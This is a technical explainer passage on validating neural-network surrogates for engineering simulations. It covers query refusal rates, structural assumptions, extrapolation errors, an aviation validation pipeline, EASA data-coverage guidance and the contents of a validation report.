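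Refusing queries reduces the time a network saves. Holt and colleagues' networks are over four million times faster than the simulation they replace. But if the engineer had similar networks and sent every query from the corners back to the simulation code, 64% of queries would still take hours, and the average query would be only about 1.6 times faster than without a network. To make the average query ten times faster, the engineer must keep refusals below 10%. The gain is even smaller if the refused queries are the slowest to simulate, as they may well be when slow runs caused the empty region.

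A report should give the share of queries refused alongside the accuracy figure, because a builder can make almost any network look accurate by refusing all but the easiest queries. Some refusals will be unnecessary, because a network can be right far from its training data. Comparing the network's predictions with the simulation on a random sample of refused queries gives an estimate of how many.

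When no simulation is available, a simple model such as a linear trend is an option. People can see how it continues into the empty region and judge whether that is plausible, but its error there is as unknown as the network's. It is a good fallback only if there is a reason, such as a physical law, to expect the trend to hold.

### Building in structure

Even a weak assumption about the function can replace some of the missing data by limiting how wrong a prediction can be. Suppose the engineer knows that the output never falls when either input rises. The value at (0.9, 0.1) must then be at least the value near (0.3, 0.1), where neither input is higher, and at most the value near (0.9, 0.7), where neither is lower. Both points are at the edge of the band. If the true function is x₁x₂, the limits are 0.03 and 0.63, and the true value is 0.09. The limits are correct but too wide to rule out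 the sum-only network's wrong prediction of 0.25.

Known bounds on the output similarly exclude absurd predictions but do not exclude plausible wrong ones. Penalties during training are weaker still, because they act only at the points where the builder applies them. Lacasa and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the correlations between a network's outputs to match those between the true values. Since it uses the training points, it does not enforce those correlations in an empty region.

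Assuming a complete formula gives precise predictions, at the risk of very large errors. Aguilar and colleagues fitted both a power law and an exponential to noisy data from each function in the earlier pair, using linear regression on suitable logarithms. The errors are percentages of the target's mean absolute value:

| True function | Assumed form | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
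| x² | Power law | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | Exponential | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | Exponential | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Power law | 3.1% | 99.8% |

Many builders would accept an error of about 3% inside the window, but the wrong formula produced that error both times. The right formula had a lower error here, but the earlier test with a wrong frequency showed that this is not guaranteed. Validation inside the data therefore cannot confirm the choice of formula, which has to be justified by physics or by runs beyond the edge of the data.

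### Reviewing someone else's network

A reviewer usually receives a finished network with a good score and has to find out what the score covers. Lacasa and colleagues, from Airbus and Madrid, designed a ten-step validation pipeline for this kind of problem. Their example network has 26 inputs describing the loads on a fuselage panel, its position and the flight manoeuvre. It predicts six reserve factors, one for each way the panel can fail. A reserve factor of 0 means an extreme risk of failure and 5 a very low one, so predictions that are too high are the dangerous ones.

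The pipeline examines the split before the score. Lacasa and colleagues considered requiring every test point to lie inside the convex hull of the training data. They rejected this because of the hull's weaknesses described earlier and the computation it takes on large data sets. They compare distances instead:

1. Group the training points into "voxels", one for each combination of the categorical inputs, such as a position along the fuselage and around it. The example has about 800.
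2. Assign the test points to the same voxels. Reject the split if more than 5% of them have a combination that is missing from the training set.
3. Use a chi-squared test to compare how the two sets are spread over the voxels. If they differ, add data to voxels with disproportionately few training points.
4. In each voxel, measure the distance from every training point to its nearest neighbour, and note the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.
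5. Count a test point as valid if its distance to the nearest training point is between those percentiles. Below them it is too close to the training data, and above them it is isolated.
6. Accept the split if at least 95% of the test points are valid.

The example passed, but a random split should score close to 95% almost automatically, because its training and test points have nearly the same nearest-neighbour distances. The engineer's random split would too, even though both corners are empty. The method can also miss near-duplicates. If every run has four near-copies, the distances among training points are also tiny, so a test point next to its own copy looks normal.

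The reviewer can make the method much more informative, without new simulations, by replacing the test points with a sample of queries. If the queries were spread evenly over the engineer's square, fewer than a third would be valid, and nearly all the others would be isolated.

Lacasa and colleagues also look for regions that contain test data but where the network predicts poorly. When they grouped the errors by stringer, the stiffener that runs along the fuselage at each position, a few stringers had a much wider spread of errors than the rest. The cause could be sparse data or more difficult physics, and an engineer can investigate both. Nobody can check every combination of inputs, since 26 inputs have about 67 million subsets. Lacasa and colleagues therefore use expert advice and measures of each input's importance to decide where to look.

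### What regulators expect

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on data coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper calls the conditions in which a model is meant to work the operational design domain (ODD). It distinguishes a data set's representativeness, which means that the data follow the right distribution, from its completeness, which means that they cover the whole ODD. The engineer's validation set matches the training set but is far from complete.

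To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the points in each. It also suggests plotting the data along two or three principal components and adding examples "to fill the empty spaces", though such a plot can hide gaps when there are many inputs. Its robustness checks include test cases from outside the ODD. If the builder changes the data or settings because of a test result, EASA warns that a new independent test set may be necessary. For safety-related uses, test data should ideally come from the real world, but EASA allows networks that replace simulations to be tested entirely on output from a high-fidelity model, so the engineer's new runs would be acceptable evidence.

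EASA does not set a required level of coverage. In Issue 02, it recommends judging completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert work. That advice draws on MLEAP, a two-year research project. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* lists data completeness and representativeness under the first of the project's three main tasks.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a stricter rule. They divide each input into bins and remove combinations of bins that are provably impossible or not critical. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one test point, and they require it to be 100%. They turn each empty combination into a new test scenario.

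Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Dividing four of its inputs into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins gives over six million combinations, about three times their 1.97 million recorded states. Removing combinations reduced the space to be verified by roughly 60%. They stress that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

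The result also depends on bin size. If the engineer divides each input into ten bins, 42 of the 100 cells contain runs, and the cell around (0.9, 0.1) is correctly listed as empty. But the point (0.5, 0.5) is in the cell where both inputs are between 0.5 and 0.6, and that cell counts as covered because the half beyond the gap contains runs. Bins half as wide would reveal the gap.

The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific lists questions for regulators to ask, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation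 evidence covers abnormal and edge cases.

For chemical models, the OECD principle calls for "a defined domain of applicability" but does not specify how to define it. Sahigara and colleagues' comparison showed that different methods can reject very different numbers of compounds, so a builder who claims that a query is inside the domain should name the method and its threshold.

### The contents of a validation report

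Readers of a validation report must be able to tell whether the measured error applies to a particular query. An RMSE and the words "held-out data" are not enough to tell them this. The table shows what the engineer could report before simulating any new cases. The assumed RMSEs are 1 on the random fifth, 3 on the strip that imitates the gap, and 2 on the runs at both edges of the band.

| Item | Entry for the two-input example |
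|---|---|
| Query distribution | Even over the square, with both inputs from 0 to 1; not chosen by a search |
| Data | 10,000 runs in which the inputs differ by less than 0.2; none with a sum between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Queries in empty regions | 68%: 4% in the gap and 64% in the corners |
| Queries in sparse regions | None; the runs are spread evenly over the rest of the band |
| Method for finding empty regions | Distance to the nearest training run, with a threshold of 0.0076 |
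| Splits | Random fifth (2,000 runs); strip with sums from 0.4 to 0.6 (1,250 runs), not used for tuning; both edges of the band (about 4,700 runs) |
| Error near the data | RMSE 1 at an average distance of 0.003 |
| Error along the band | RMSE 3 at distances up to 0.07 |
| Error across the band | RMSE 2 at distances up to 0.07, measured only inside the band |
| Expected error in use | RMSE 1.4 for queries in the band and the gap; unknown for the whole square |
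| Untested regions | Both corners; 49% of all queries are farther across the band than any test reached |
| Restriction on use | Send queries from the corners to the simulation code (64% of queries) |

The entry for sparse regions would matter more for a real data set, where it should give the number of validation points in each sparse region. If a search chooses the queries, the first entry should describe the search, and the report should include simulated results for the designs the search returned.

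The 100 runs from the corners would fill the largest gap in this table. If their RMSE is 10, the expected error over the whole square is about 8.0, and the measurements justify the restriction on use. If the RMSE is close to 1, the engineer can consider lifting the restriction.
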